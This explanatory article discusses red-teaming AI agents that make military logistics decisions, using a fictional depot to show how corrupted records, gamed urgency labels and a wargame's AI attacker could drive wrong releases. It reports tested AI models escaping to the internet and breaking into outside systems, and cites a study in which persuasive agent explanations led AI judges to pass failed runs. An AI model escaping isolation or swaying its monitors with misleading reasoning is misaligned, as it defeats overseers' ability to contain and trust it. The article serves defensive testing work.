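# Red teaming AI agents that make military logistics decisions

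## What do AI agents decide in military logistics, and why red team them?

Military logistics is the work of getting fuel, ammunition, food, medical supplies and spare parts to the units that need them, while keeping enough in store for later requests. Armed forces have long kept logistics records in software. A newer aim is to have AI systems make some of the decisions too, such as which request to fill first, which warehouse should fill it, and what to send when the exact item has run out. A decision agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out such actions within the authority someone has given it. An armed force can red team an agent before trusting it with real stock. Testers play an adversary, or create hostile conditions, and try to make the agent decide wrongly or break its rules.

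Public evidence is patchy. No published exercise seems to have tested a military logistics agent against unusual combinations of inputs, badly timed events and a flood of exceptions together. Military sources describe fairly well what the systems do and what commanders fear. Test results have to come mostly from civilian agents that do comparable work, and evidence for some of the mechanisms has to come from ordinary software.

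### One request, from unit to delivery

Suppose a truck company in the field needs six fuel pumps. Forms and job titles vary by service, but someone has to make the same few decisions before the pumps arrive.

A clerk in the company enters the pump's stock number, the quantity, the place and date of delivery, and how urgently it is needed. A person or a program then checks that the number exists, that the pump fits the truck, and that the unit is allowed to have it. Three other units may want the same pump, and each had a reason to mark its own request urgent, so whoever sets the priority has to judge how much weight to give that label. The next choice is whether to get the pump from the nearest depot, another depot, a neighbouring unit's surplus, or a manufacturer. If the exact model has run out, a substitute may do, but one wrong row in a compatibility table can lead to the wrong part being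 shipped. Someone also has to decide whether to send all six pumps at once, or four now and two later. After that, somebody picks a carrier and a route, perhaps choosing between space on tomorrow's aircraft and a truck that leaves tonight.

At any stage, the agent may also have to decide whether to pass an exception to a person, called a reviewer. An exception is a case that the agent cannot complete by its normal rules, because a check failed or no rule fits. Passing it on is called a referral. Whether to refer may be the agent's most important decision, since human review protects only the cases that reach a human. Once the pumps arrive, the unit confirms receipt and the stock record changes. The next request starts from the new figures, so a wrong entry on Monday becomes an input to Tuesday's decisions.

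A prototype from Accenture Federal Services, a contractor, suggests how much of this chain software could take over. Google Public Sector's *From backlogs to battle-ready* (2026), a sponsored article, describes the prototype, a pipeline called Quartermaster AI in which four agents handle routing, resolving, eligibility and compatibility. They check a parts order against the military's stock numbers, and the order is then automatically approved, matched with a proposed alternative, sent to human review or automatically rejected. According to the article, manually processing even a fast-tracked critical order takes 45 minutes to 24 hours or more, while validation by the agents takes under three minutes. These are a vendor's figures for a proof of concept. The article also presents the four outcomes as options for the user, so a red team would first need to find out whether the software or the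 user makes the final choice.

### Forecasts, recommendations, bots and agents

People in the field use "AI" for at least four kinds of software, and the possible effects of a fault differ a good deal among them.

A forecast estimates something but doesn't change anything by itself. The US Army's Weapon System 360, for instance, combines data on supplies, repair parts and industrial capacity so that commanders can project a unit's readiness (DVIDS, *How Army Sustainment is shaping the future battlefield*, 2026). A recommendation adds a proposed action. *NGC2 at the Tactical Edge* (Olsen, 2026) describes a screen in the Army's prototype command system that shows a company will need fuel in 18 hours and proposes a place to put it in advance. A person still has to order the fuel moved.

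Scripted bots do act, but unlike decision agents, they don't choose what to do. They repeat a fixed series of steps, such as copying a record from one system to another, and can run all night unattended. *DLA Citizen Developers collaborate to build better bots* (Arevalo, 2025) reports that the bots at the US Defense Logistics Agency follow rules and require "no decision-making".

| Kind of software | What it does about the pumps | Who or what chooses | Acts without a person? |
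|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Estimates that the company will need six next week | Nobody yet | No |
| Recommendation | Proposes sending six from the nearest depot | A person | No |
| Scripted bot | Files a reorder whenever stock falls below a set number | Whoever wrote the rule | Yes |
| Decision agent | Picks the depot, quantity and carrier, and places the order | The agent, within its limits | Yes |

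These distinctions are less clear in practice. If an officer has two hundred recommendations to clear and approves them all unread, the software is effectively making the decisions. Still, readers can apply the table to any system in the news by checking whether it chooses and whether it acts.

### What is in use in 2026

The most striking claim of autonomy comes from the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which manages the global supply chain for the US armed forces. In September 2026, *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reported that nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" were already running autonomously there. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) reports that the agency handles $55 billion to $60 billion of supply-chain activity a year and roughly 13 billion transactions.

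The agency's own accounts are more modest. Arevalo writes that it has run unattended bots since 2018. By February 2021 it had put bots into 109 processes, 86 of which needed no human interaction, according to Molinaro (2021) in *Pentagon’s logistics agency utilizes software bots to improve accuracy, efficiency*. So "running autonomously" is an old description at DLA, and it could apply to either a scripted bot or an agent. Skelton (2026) reports in *Bot boost* that one DLA team's bots now route referrals, generate reports, notify suppliers, retrieve proof of delivery and clean up after contract awards. Many of the nearly 200 could plausibly be bots of this sort under a newer name, but this is unconfirmed.

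The agency's leaders also describe AI as support for staff. Adarryl Roberts, its chief information officer, told a conference in February 2026 that AI systems are not yet completely trustworthy and should be a decision enabler rather than a decision maker (Mahoney, 2026, *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality*). He has also described the coming "digital employee" as an assistant to the workforce (Defense Logistics Agency, 2026, *A conversation with the chief information officer*). In August, the head of the agency's new AI centre pictured agents running in the background and flagging things for staff to look at (Goulait, 2026, *Agency Transformation Center to aid AI adoption, modernize operations*).

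There is also pressure to refer fewer orders to people, though. The agency already handled about 10,000 automated contract orders a day in late 2025, and Nextgov's *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency’s end-to-end operations, CIO says* (2025) quotes Roberts as saying the next step is to keep orders automated "without having to kick out for a human to go and fix it". That is a sensible goal for an agency of this size, but software would then settle more of the odd cases that people handle today because the rules do not fit them.

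US Transportation Command, or Transcom, moves troops and cargo for the whole US military. When Operation Epic Fury, the war with Iran, began in February 2026, the command put data scientists on the floor of its operations centre and asked them for a working prototype of each tool within 24 hours. Transcom's chief data and AI officer, Ryan Samuelson, told Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, that they built about 33 apps in the first two weeks. Two of the tools only gave people information. One summarised diplomatic cables that might affect bases or overflight rights, and the other gave the commander an account of the past day's movements and late arrivals in about 15 seconds.

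Other Transcom tools come closer to making decisions. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* reports that some tools anticipated demand for munitions, that the team used a product for orchestrating AI agents, and that agents assessed airfields after Spain blocked access early in the operation. Samuelson said that about half of the early tools remain in use. An assessment of an airfield is still advice, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, classes Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform on which the tools run, as decision support. The figure of 33 comes from one official. The publicly known tools are advisory, but many details are classified, so Transcom could have others that are not.

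Manifest, the Marine Corps "logistics decision engine" made by the company Tagup, is the clearest case of a system that advises people, despite its name. Planners at Marine Corps Forces, Pacific, currently query several databases and build a spreadsheet to learn whether a deployed unit has what it needs, which can take days. Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026) reports that the command is testing whether Manifest can, within hours, gather those data and generate alternative courses of action for people to choose from, showing how each would affect readiness, cost and risk. A handful of Marine units already use the platform at lower levels, and Tagup says it has cut purchasing costs in medical logistics by 25 percent.

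None of these systems, as publicly described, clearly releases or orders supplies on its own judgment, but there are plans to give AI a larger role. *AI-Driven Sustainment in Contested Logistics*, an article from the U.S. Army, proposes tools that would reroute shipments and help set supply priorities when ports are damaged, and Olsen expects "autonomous resupply orchestration" in future exercises. Army Cyber Command offers a clearer example, outside logistics, of how an armed force might give agents more autonomy. It is building a workforce of AI agents and decides task by task, as it watches them perform, what they may do alone. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), its commander said in October that for now every task still has a human in the loop.

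These examples are all American, so they don't show what other armed forces do. But other countries may adopt American practices. Defense One (2026) reports that the Pentagon is working on AI with the other Five Eyes countries (the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and a few NATO and Asian allies, partly to help them avoid mistakes it has already made.

### Why logistics invites interference

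In September 2026 General Randall Reed, the head of Transcom, warned that adversaries may use AI to manipulate algorithms and lead military logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence". The warning applies closely to decision agents. *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (Lawrence, 2026) reports it and the reasoning behind it. Supply systems aim for regular processes and just-in-time delivery with as little waste as possible, which works when the setting is secure and information is good. In war, the same regularity lets an enemy work out what will move and when, and the lack of slack lets a small disruption spread. Reed expects the enemy to contest the supply chain at any point, inside or outside the military.

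The last point matters most for an agent because other people write much of what it reads. Units enter requests, suppliers post delivery dates, carriers report positions, and warehouses count stock. An enemy who can alter one of those records can influence the agent without having access to it. GovCIO Media's *DLA CIO* reports that Roberts spoke of protecting AI-driven decision pipelines and securing small suppliers in the same speech, and the two tasks belong together. Mahoney reports that Roberts also raised the problem of adversaries who target connectivity to disable AI-driven tools.

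Reed proposes using more AI to randomise routes and predict friction. This may well help against an enemy who studies patterns. But an agent that deliberately varies its routes is harder to test, because testers have no single expected route to compare its choice against.

In contrast to the warning, Olsen, an Army colonel, argues for starting with logistics. Logistics decisions concern readiness and resupply rather than lethal action, so logistics is a lower-risk place to build trust in AI. A mistaken fuel forecast does not kill anyone by itself, and an officer who has seen many forecasts prove accurate can better judge when to rely on the next one. Logistics also produces huge amounts of measurable data, from inventories to fuel use, which is useful for training models.

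Olsen and Reed can both be right because they are comparing different things. Olsen compares the harm from one logistics decision with the harm from one decision to fire, while Reed considers how much an enemy gains by corrupting many logistics decisions at once. Olsen's claim is about decision support, where a person can ignore bad advice, and it gets weaker as that person becomes less involved. Some logistics mistakes are also slow to repair. According to MeriTalk's report on defence data, Roberts told an audience that some weapon-system parts take two to five years to buy, produce and deliver. If an agent sends the last of those parts to the wrong base, the error may take a long time to correct.

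The existing process also has risks. In Mahoney's report, Roberts advised against waiting for perfect data because people already make decisions with imperfect data. A Pentagon official quoted by Defense One called the old way of working the riskiest course of all. These are reasons to compare an agent with the staff it would replace, but they aren't evidence of how the agent behaves when someone is trying to mislead it.

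### What red teaming adds to other tests

Ordinary testing checks that a system does what it should. Skelton describes how DLA does this for scripted bots: before release, the staff who built a bot test it under a wide variety of conditions, and they keep test plans and demonstration videos for later audit. This can work well for a bot because someone wrote down every action it can take, but no such list exists for a decision agent. A red team therefore starts from a harm, such as a controlled item leaving the depot without approval, and works backwards to the conditions that might cause it.

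Penetration testing is narrower, since testers try to break into a computer system and succeed if they gain access. In military computing, "red team" often refers to simulated attacks of this kind. In a thesis described in DVIDS's *NPS Marine Corps Grad Delivers AI-Driven Decision Advantage to 2nd MLG*, a Marine officer used machine learning on red-team logs to work out whether each simulated cyberattack had succeeded.

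A red team can test a decision agent without breaking into any system. If a clerk with a valid login overstates the urgency of a request, or a supplier posts a delivery date that turns out to be wrong, the pumps can go to the wrong company even though every message is genuine and every account is authorised. A penetration test would find nothing wrong. The two methods overlap when a red team assumes that an intruder has already got in and studies what the agent does next.

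Hostile conditions can also arise without an enemy. A storm that closes a road, a network that drops out for twenty minutes or a sudden rush of requests can put an agent in the same position as a deliberate attack, and a red team can stage any of them. The team can prove that a fault exists by finding it, but it shows much less when it finds none. That is a problem for the official who makes the fielding decision, the formal judgment that units may use the system in operations.

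### A fictional depot

Real military agents are hard to discuss in detail, partly because so much about them is secret and partly because a worked example of a fault could be a recipe. The illustrations from here on use an invented depot with one decision agent, which receives requests from units and releases stock to them. The depot's policy, meaning the written rules and limits of authority that the agent's decisions must respect, is short:

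- The agent may release stock worth up to $50,000 without approval.
- It must leave five days' supply of every item in the depot.
- A controlled item always needs a person's approval.
- Urgent requests take a shorter path with fewer checks.
- Any case that fits no rule, or fails a check, goes to four reviewers, who each handle ten cases an hour.
- A referral that nobody answers within an hour expires.

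About 30 referrals an hour arrive on a normal day. The reviewers can handle 40 between them, so a quarter of their time is spare.

An agent can violate policy or make an incorrect decision, and either can happen without the other. A policy violation is an action that the policy forbids, whatever its result. An agent that sends $60,000 of generators to a field hospital without approval has violated the policy, even if the generators save lives. An incorrect decision is one that serves the mission badly given the available facts, whether or not it breaks a rule. An agent may follow every rule and still decide incorrectly if it sends $40,000 of uncontrolled parts to a unit that can wait, when the records show that another unit is stranded without those parts.

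The agent needs a forecast to apply the five-day rule, even though the rule looks the simplest of the six. Say the depot holds 60 fuel pumps at $900 each, and units draw eight a day. Five days' supply is 40 pumps, so the agent may release 20. If someone corrupts the consumption record to show four a day, the reserve falls to 20 and the agent may release 40 pumps. Those are worth $36,000, which is under the limit for release without approval. If the agent releases them, the 20 pumps left will last two and a half days at the true rate of use.

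## How is an exercise run, and how does it recognise a wrong decision?

Suppose a red team wants to know whether a false consumption record would let 40 fuel pumps leave the depot. The team first agrees with the depot's owners what it may do, and decides whose behaviour to imitate and how much it will know about the agent. It then sets up an isolated copy of the system, makes its attempts, logs what happens, scores each run and writes a report. Most of this is ordinary security practice, but scoring is harder than in a penetration test, where the tester usually knows whether a break-in worked. Here the team may not know which of four units should have got the pumps.

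Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teams should work as a specialised branch of cyber red teaming, which has decades of procedure they could use. They draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which the team and the system's owner agree on terms, and none reported scanning the system for weak points. None of the cyber papers mentioned attacking an AI component. Teams may do more than they publish, but each set of papers left out something the other covered.

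Some people argue instead that AI is fundamentally different from other software, and that making AI red teams follow the security model would impose the wrong structure while the field is changing fast. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers ignore the distinction and target the weakest part of a system. This seems right for the depot, because the agent depends on databases, user accounts and messages from other systems. A team that tested only the AI model would miss most of the ways to mislead the agent.

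A security framing can also be too narrow. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, cites a definition from the US standards institute under which a red team emulates an adversary's attack. That definition doesn't cover disruptions such as storms. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) complain in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking and has shrunk to a hunt for flaws in generative models. They want teams to ask what the designers did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in real conditions, and to start asking before anyone builds the system. A depot red team can borrow its procedures from security and still ask that wider question.

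### Agreeing the scope

A red team works backwards from harms, so the owners and the team begin by listing them. Majumdar and colleagues advise owners to state what the system must never do as well as what it should do, because people often discover unspoken assumptions when they write down what it must never do. At the depot, one harm might be a stranded unit going without parts that the depot had in stock.

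Sinha and colleagues suggest assigning each asset a business or mission value at this point. Price is a poor substitute for that value, because a $900 fuel pump can matter more than a $60,000 generator if trucks can't move without the pump. Someone who knows the units therefore has to help rank the harms.

The two sides then write rules of engagement, which in security testing means the terms of the test. These cover which records the team may alter, who can halt the exercise, and whom to tell if the team finds that the live depot has the same fault. They should also specify whether the four reviewers take part. Leaving the reviewers out makes the exercise simpler, but then nobody learns whether one of them would have caught the bad release.

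### Four sources of trouble

The team next decides what to simulate. It can play an enemy who has got into the depot's data, a dishonest supplier or a friendly unit, or it can stage wartime disorder with no attacker.

| Source of trouble | What it can change | Aim | Depot case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy in the data | Records it has no right to touch | To make the depot run short, or send stock to the wrong place | Halves the recorded rate of use for fuel pumps |
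| Dishonest supplier | Its own delivery dates, quantities and part descriptions | To keep a contract or get paid | Promises 50 pumps for tomorrow that it doesn't have |
| Friendly unit gaming the rules | Its own requests | To get its supplies sooner | Marks routine requests urgent to get the path with fewer checks |
| Wartime disorder | Anything, including several inputs at once | None | A network failure leaves stock counts two hours old while requests triple |

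Better passwords might stop the enemy, but they won't stop a supplier or unit that already has a valid account. The enemy may change tactics after each failure, so the red team has to do the same. Disorder doesn't adapt, but it can corrupt stock counts, delivery dates and requests on the same afternoon, which might be hard for an attacker to do.

The friendly unit is perhaps the easiest to overlook. Its clerk may not consider it cheating to mark a request urgent, especially if routine requests have been arriving late. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to explore how users might game a system, and cite research finding that most AI experts fail to consider insider risks. They also warn that real load patterns can set off cascading failures, which are closer to the disorder in the last row.

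A recent game gives some idea of what a capable enemy might target. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a tabletop exercise held on 21 July 2026. Members of two House committees played the United States, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played China. The scenario was a crisis over Taiwan in summer 2027. Each side spread a limited number of tokens over ten targets and won a target by having three more tokens there than its opponent. Five targets were traditional, such as ports and freight rail. The other five concerned AI and data, including logistics optimisation, sensor manipulation and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads).

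The agent first disrupted West Coast ports for roughly three to five days. In its second move it attacked ports again, along with logistics software and the services that connect shippers, carriers, terminals and government customers. By the third move it was attacking undefended AI logistics software, including the data and workflows used to forecast demand and schedule cargo. Its targets included model inputs, vendor connections and human approval processes.

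Nobody attacked any real software in this game. The designers put the AI targets on the board, and the rules rewarded an attacker for going where the defender had few tokens. So the game shows little about how easily an enemy could corrupt logistics software, or whether Beijing would choose to. It is more useful as a source of ideas for what the assumed enemy might try, because a red team that thinks mainly about the AI model could easily leave vendor connections and approval processes out of its scope.

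### Why the team needs logisticians

A security specialist can work out who can write to the consumption record and whether anyone would notice a change. That person may not know that eight pumps a day is normal for the depot, or that a sudden fall to four would look odd in the week before an offensive but plausible after a brigade has left. A logistician knows these things, and which shortages units can work around, but may never have considered whether a supplier's account can edit the compatibility table.

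Without logisticians, the team is likely to produce clever attacks with trivial effects. It also needs security specialists, because a team that stages realistic shortages may still miss the shared account that would let an outsider create one. Majumdar and colleagues also argue for mixed teams, in which domain specialists assess real-world effects while technical staff look for flaws in the model. They cite research showing that many red teamers have little training outside their technical field.

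### Access and isolation

How much the team knows about the agent affects what it can find. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists four levels of access that its red team will try: white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box. In a white-box test, the team can usually inspect everything, including the model, code and instructions. Gray-box access is partial, and black-box access lets the team send inputs and see outputs. Hidden-box presumably means the team cannot query the system and has to observe it from outside.

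A team with white-box access probably finds more faults per day. At the depot, it could read how the agent calculates five days' supply and go straight to the figures the agent uses. Black-box testing gives a better idea of what a supplier could discover from outside, but if the team finds nothing, it may only have run out of time. A real enemy might have months, so it makes sense to give the team some of the knowledge an enemy could gain in that time.

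The team works on a copy of the depot system with invented stock, dummy accounts and simulated carriers. The copy must have its own passwords and no connection to the live depot, because an order that reached the live system could send out a real truck. According to CSIS, in July 2026 OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills found a way onto the internet and broke into an outside organisation's systems. The isolation therefore has to withstand attempts by the agent to get out, as well as mistakes by the testers.

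A copy never exactly matches the original, because its reviewers know they are in an exercise and its records may be tidier than real ones. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, stress that test evidence supports a claim about the fielded system only as far as the test conditions match real use. They add that an agent with a lasting memory can change from week to week even if its software stays the same. The depot team should therefore save the agent's memory along with the software version, and start every run from the same saved state unless it is testing the effect of memory.

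### Attempts and logs

As a baseline for each attempt, the team first runs an ordinary day with a true consumption record, then runs the same day with the false one. If the agent releases 40 pumps in both runs, the false record didn't cause the release.

One pair of runs is not enough, because an agent may act differently on the same inputs. Richard and colleagues explain that each step shapes the next, so a small early difference can grow as the agent works. The team might run each version ten times. If the agent releases too many pumps in seven runs with the false record and none with the true one, the false record probably affects the decision. If the counts are two and one, the team needs more runs before it can conclude much.

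The log should record the agent's trajectory, meaning every step it took, including the data it read and the tools it used. For a pump request, that means the request as it arrived, each record the agent consulted and its value at that moment, every command the agent sent, and who approved what and when. Testers can't reconstruct all this from the scenario, because the agent chooses some of its own sources. Richard and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical ship-tracking system that queries different sensors under different test conditions, so testers can't easily tell whether a condition changed the outcome directly or only by changing which sensors the system queried.

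The agent should not be able to edit its own log, because its edits could hide, intentionally or not, the step the team most needs to see.

### What counts as a wrong decision?

To score a run, the team needs an oracle, a standard or procedure for judging whether behaviour was right. A calculator can be checked against arithmetic, but a request for six pumps that three other units also want may have several reasonable answers, and experienced logisticians may disagree about the best one. Testers call this the oracle problem, which Richard and colleagues describe as the difficulty of defining correct behaviour in ambiguous cases that require open-ended reasoning.

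For each run, the team has to ask whether the decision served the mission and whether the policy allowed it. The depot has 60 pumps and must keep 40 in reserve, which gives an example of each combination of answers.

| | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The agent releases six pumps to a company with six stranded trucks. | The agent releases 25 pumps to a convoy that cannot move without them. Only 35 remain, but 50 more arrive in the morning. |
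| Incorrect | The agent releases 20 pumps to a unit stocking up for next month, while a company with stranded trucks waits. | The agent releases a controlled radio, without approval, to a unit that already has a spare. |

In the stocking-up case the agent obeys every rule. It leaves exactly 40 pumps, and the 20 it releases cost $18,000, well under its limit. But it has used up all the pumps it may release, so the stranded company must wait for a reviewer. A team that counted only forbidden actions, as an attack success rate does, would score this run as a pass.

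In the convoy case, by contrast, the agent did some good by breaking a rule, so a team that looked only at results would reward it. But the agent could have sent the request to a reviewer, which the rules allow when a request fails the reserve check. The team should record the violation and tell the owners that their rule blocked a sound release.

Whether a decision was correct depends on what the agent could have known when it made it, not on later events. If the 50 pumps fail to arrive because a bridge collapses overnight, the release to the convoy was still sensible on the facts available. The case with the false consumption record is harder to score. An agent that released 40 pumps because of that record broke the five-day rule, but whether it also decided wrongly depends on what else it could read. If the depot's issue slips showed eight pumps leaving each day, the agent could have noticed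 the conflict. If every available record showed four, the agent may have decided as well as anyone could, and the fault lies in the data it was given.

Logisticians can reduce the oracle problem by writing down the acceptable answers to each scenario before they see the agent's decision. Two of them can do this separately, and the team can set aside scenarios on which they disagree. The team can also change something that should not matter, such as the order of two equal requests in a list, and see whether the decision changes. This can reveal a fault even when the team doesn't know the best answer. Richard and colleagues include paired comparisons among the methods for cases with no known right answer, but they note that the evidence is indirect. An agent could give the same bad answer both times.

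### Rules that are ambiguous, conflicting or missing

Scoring the policy column of the table depends on rules that people can read in different ways, even though it looks easier than scoring the mission column. If a unit asks for $30,000 of parts at nine o'clock and another $30,000 at ten, whether the agent can approve both depends on whether its $50,000 limit applies to each request or to the whole day. Similarly, "five days' supply" could mean five days at last month's rate of use or at the rate planners expect once an offensive begins.

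Rules can also conflict. Urgent requests go through fewer checks, while controlled items always need approval. The word "always" suggests that an urgent request for a controlled item still needs approval, but the policy doesn't specify which checks urgent requests skip, so a programmer could reasonably build it either way. Other cases have no rule, such as sending a similar pump when the exact one has run out. In principle the agent should refer such a case because no rule fits, but it may treat the absence of a ban as permission.

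Richard and colleagues give a military example of why broad categories don't help much. An imaginary agent proposes two reassignments of units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack starts. A tester who groups both as "unit reassignment" and tries only one could miss the dangerous case. Richard and colleagues add that such a system exercises whatever authority its tools give it, whether or not a commander has granted that authority. Similarly, if the depot's release command accepts any quantity, the agent can in practice release any quantity, and the $50,000 limit depends on the agent interpreting and following the sentence that states it.

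The team should ask the policy's owner to clarify unclear rules, ideally before the first attempt, and record the ruling. If nobody can say what the right action was, the team should record the finding as a problem with the policy rather than the agent. Marking the agent down for choosing one of two reasonable readings would make the results look worse without helping the owners see what to fix.

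### A good result can hide a forbidden step

Suppose the depot's final records show that a field hospital received a controlled drug and that a reviewer approved it, but the log shows that the agent released the drug at 10:02 and the reviewer approved it at 10:09. If the reviewer had refused, it would have been too late to stop the release.

Richard and colleagues warn that grading only the final answer misses many failures of this sort, including the wrong choice of tool, steps in the wrong order and irreversible side effects. They recommend judging the trajectory instead. This takes more work, and it can be unfair if the judge insists on one path when several would do. For the drug, the order of approval and release matters, but it probably doesn't matter whether the agent checked the stock count before or after the hospital's address.

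### Human judges, rule checkers and AI judges

The team has three main ways to read its logs, and each suits a different part of the job.

| Judge | Useful for | Main weakness | Sensible use at the depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logisticians | Deciding whether the pumps went where they did most good | They are slow and may disagree | Serious or disputed runs |
| Rule checker | Confirming that approval came before every controlled release | It misses anything that nobody has written as a precise rule | Every run |
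| AI judge | Searching long logs for odd behaviour | Its verdict can change for bad reasons | Choosing which runs people should read |

If a logistician needs ten minutes to read one log, reading the logs of a thousand runs takes about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. Treating the reviewers' own approvals as proof that a decision was right would be faster but unreliable, because, as Richard and colleagues observe, approval rates rise both when a system improves and when approving becomes a habit.

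A rule checker is ordinary software that checks each log against a formal rule, such as "no controlled item leaves before a person approves it". It always gives the same result for the same log and takes very little computing power. But someone first has to define the events the rule refers to. If the depot's software records an approval when a reviewer opens a case rather than when the reviewer accepts it, the checker will pass releases that nobody approved. A checker also can't be used to judge whether a unit stocking up for next month should have waited.

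An AI judge is a language model that reads the log and applies a written scoring guide. Richard and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which judges that gathered their own evidence came close to human reliability on software tasks. The newer studies they cite are less encouraging. Lù and colleagues (2025) built the first benchmark to test AI judges against expert labels of agents' trajectories, and no judge did well on every type of task. Weng and colleagues (2026) found that verdicts changed when testers reworded the scoring guide without changing its meaning.

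Khalifa and colleagues (2026) changed an agent's stated reasoning but left its actions alone, and the rate at which judges passed failed runs (the false-positive rate) rose by up to 90%. An agent that releases the wrong pumps might therefore get a better score if it gives a convincing explanation. An enemy who can influence the explanation might hide an attack this way.

These measurements don't come from military logistics, and 90% is the worst case, not a typical one. They still support Richard and colleagues' conclusion that AI judges are better for exploration and for sorting runs than for certifying a system. A team can check its judge by mixing in runs whose correct verdict the team already knows, including some that look harmless but aren't. It could also show the judge only the actions and data, without the agent's explanations. That should block this trick, but it would also remove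 clues that might expose a different fault.

### The report

A useful finding gives the owners enough detail to reproduce the fault. For the false consumption record, the report would include the agent's saved state, the altered figure, the number of runs and how many went wrong, and the log of at least one failed run. It would also state how the team judged the result, because a rule checker's verdict should be challenged differently from a logistician's opinion.

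The report should separate faults in the agent from faults in the policy and the data, because different people will have to fix them. Majumdar and colleagues say that owners should then rank the problems by risk, fix them and check that the fixes haven't caused new ones. Otherwise, they argue, red teaming is just for show. Sinha and colleagues say that many well-known weaknesses in AI have no known fix, unlike ordinary software faults, which a small code change can often remove. The report may therefore have to recommend limiting what the agent can do, even when the team understands exactly how an attack worked.

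### What SABER has done

In March 2025, Pentagon programme manager Nathaniel Bastian wrote, "Operational AI red-teaming does not exist," in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a set of slides for prospective contractors (Bastian, 2025). Researchers had already attacked many AI models in laboratories, but according to Bastian, nobody had combined physical, electronic, cyber and AI attacks against a whole military system in the setting where troops would use it.

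The slides contrast this with the Pentagon's cybersecurity tests, which follow a set order. Testers first work out the security requirements and map where an attacker could get in. They then work with the system's owners to find weaknesses, and only later act as adversaries. AI security had no equivalent sequence. According to Bastian, the Pentagon also lacked a testing ground, adequate tools, and guidelines for certifying and using AI red teams.

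SABER, the DARPA programme that Bastian manages, is meant to build a team and a process that others can copy. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian describes four stages over about two years: four months of preparation, nine months of tests on uncrewed ground vehicles, nine months of tests on drones, and a final period for writing up the lessons. Bastian also says that earlier work focused too much on the model, although an attacker could interfere with the surroundings, the sensors or the data links. The same concern applies to the depot, where stock counts and unit requests take the place of sensor readings.

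SABER scores its red team with a formula:

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

R is the team's effectiveness. P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of creating the attack, adjusted to a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to one. Suppose a vehicle averages 10 km/h normally and 6 km/h under attack, so P is 0.6. If T and C are both 0.5 and the weights are equal, R is about 1.88. An attack that slows the vehicle to 3 km/h, with T and C unchanged, raises R by 23%, to about 2.31. The plan for each exercise was to measure a baseline in the first of four experiments and beat it by 10%, 20% and then 40% in the other three.

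The formula works fairly well for a ground vehicle because speed is easy to measure. It seems to work less well for drones. The slides list mission failure rate as the figure under attack, which, taken literally, means a more successful attack would lower the team's score. A logistics agent would be even harder to score because it has no measure of performance as simple as speed. For example, the depot might release as many pumps per hour under attack as on a normal day but send them all to the wrong units.

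DARPA's *SABER* limits the programme to autonomous ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years, so it was not designed to test an agent like the depot's. The FAQ excludes language models and focuses on discriminative AI, meaning models that classify or detect things, such as obstacles in a camera image. The programme also does not cover making the tested systems more robust, although the red team will share feedback with their developers. Its methods might still carry over to logistics, including varying the red team's access, running events of at least seven days and counting the effect on decisions made by a supervising human.

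The public record since 2025 consists mainly of contracts. Two award notices under the programme's name, both dated 1 February 2026, list $3,888,370 for BAE Systems (SAM Daily, 2026) and $4,699,075 for Lockheed Martin (BidPulsar, 2026). Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported that more awards might follow. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks on AI systems and take part in field tests. The three awards total about $12.6 million.

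If the two-year schedule started with the February awards, the ground-vehicle tests would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and should be well under way. No results appear to be public. That isn't strong evidence of delay or failure, because participants in the exercises need Secret clearance and DARPA must review anything they want to publish.

### The Pentagon's crowdsourced pilots

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has tried a more open method, inviting a large group to look for faults through its Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming programme. OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* reports that an exercise in spring 2024 offered participants a financial bounty. A later pilot, announced in January 2025, dealt with military medicine. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran it with help from the Defense Health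 Agency, according to Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025).

Fox reports in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* that more than 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, compared three language models on two tasks, summarising clinical notes and answering questions as a medical advice chatbot. They produced over 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases.

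That figure counts possible problems, and several people may have found the same one. Readers would need the number of attempts to calculate a failure rate, and the severity of each problem to judge the danger. The models in the pilot also wrote text for people to read, whereas a decision agent can release stock before anyone has read its output.

The choice of participants is more relevant to logistics than the number of findings. A clinician can notice that a fluent summary has left out an important allergy, which a security specialist might well miss. Supply clerks could notice similar omissions by the depot's agent, and they would also know which of its rules their units have already learned to get around.

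## How can inputs that are each acceptable combine into a wrong decision?

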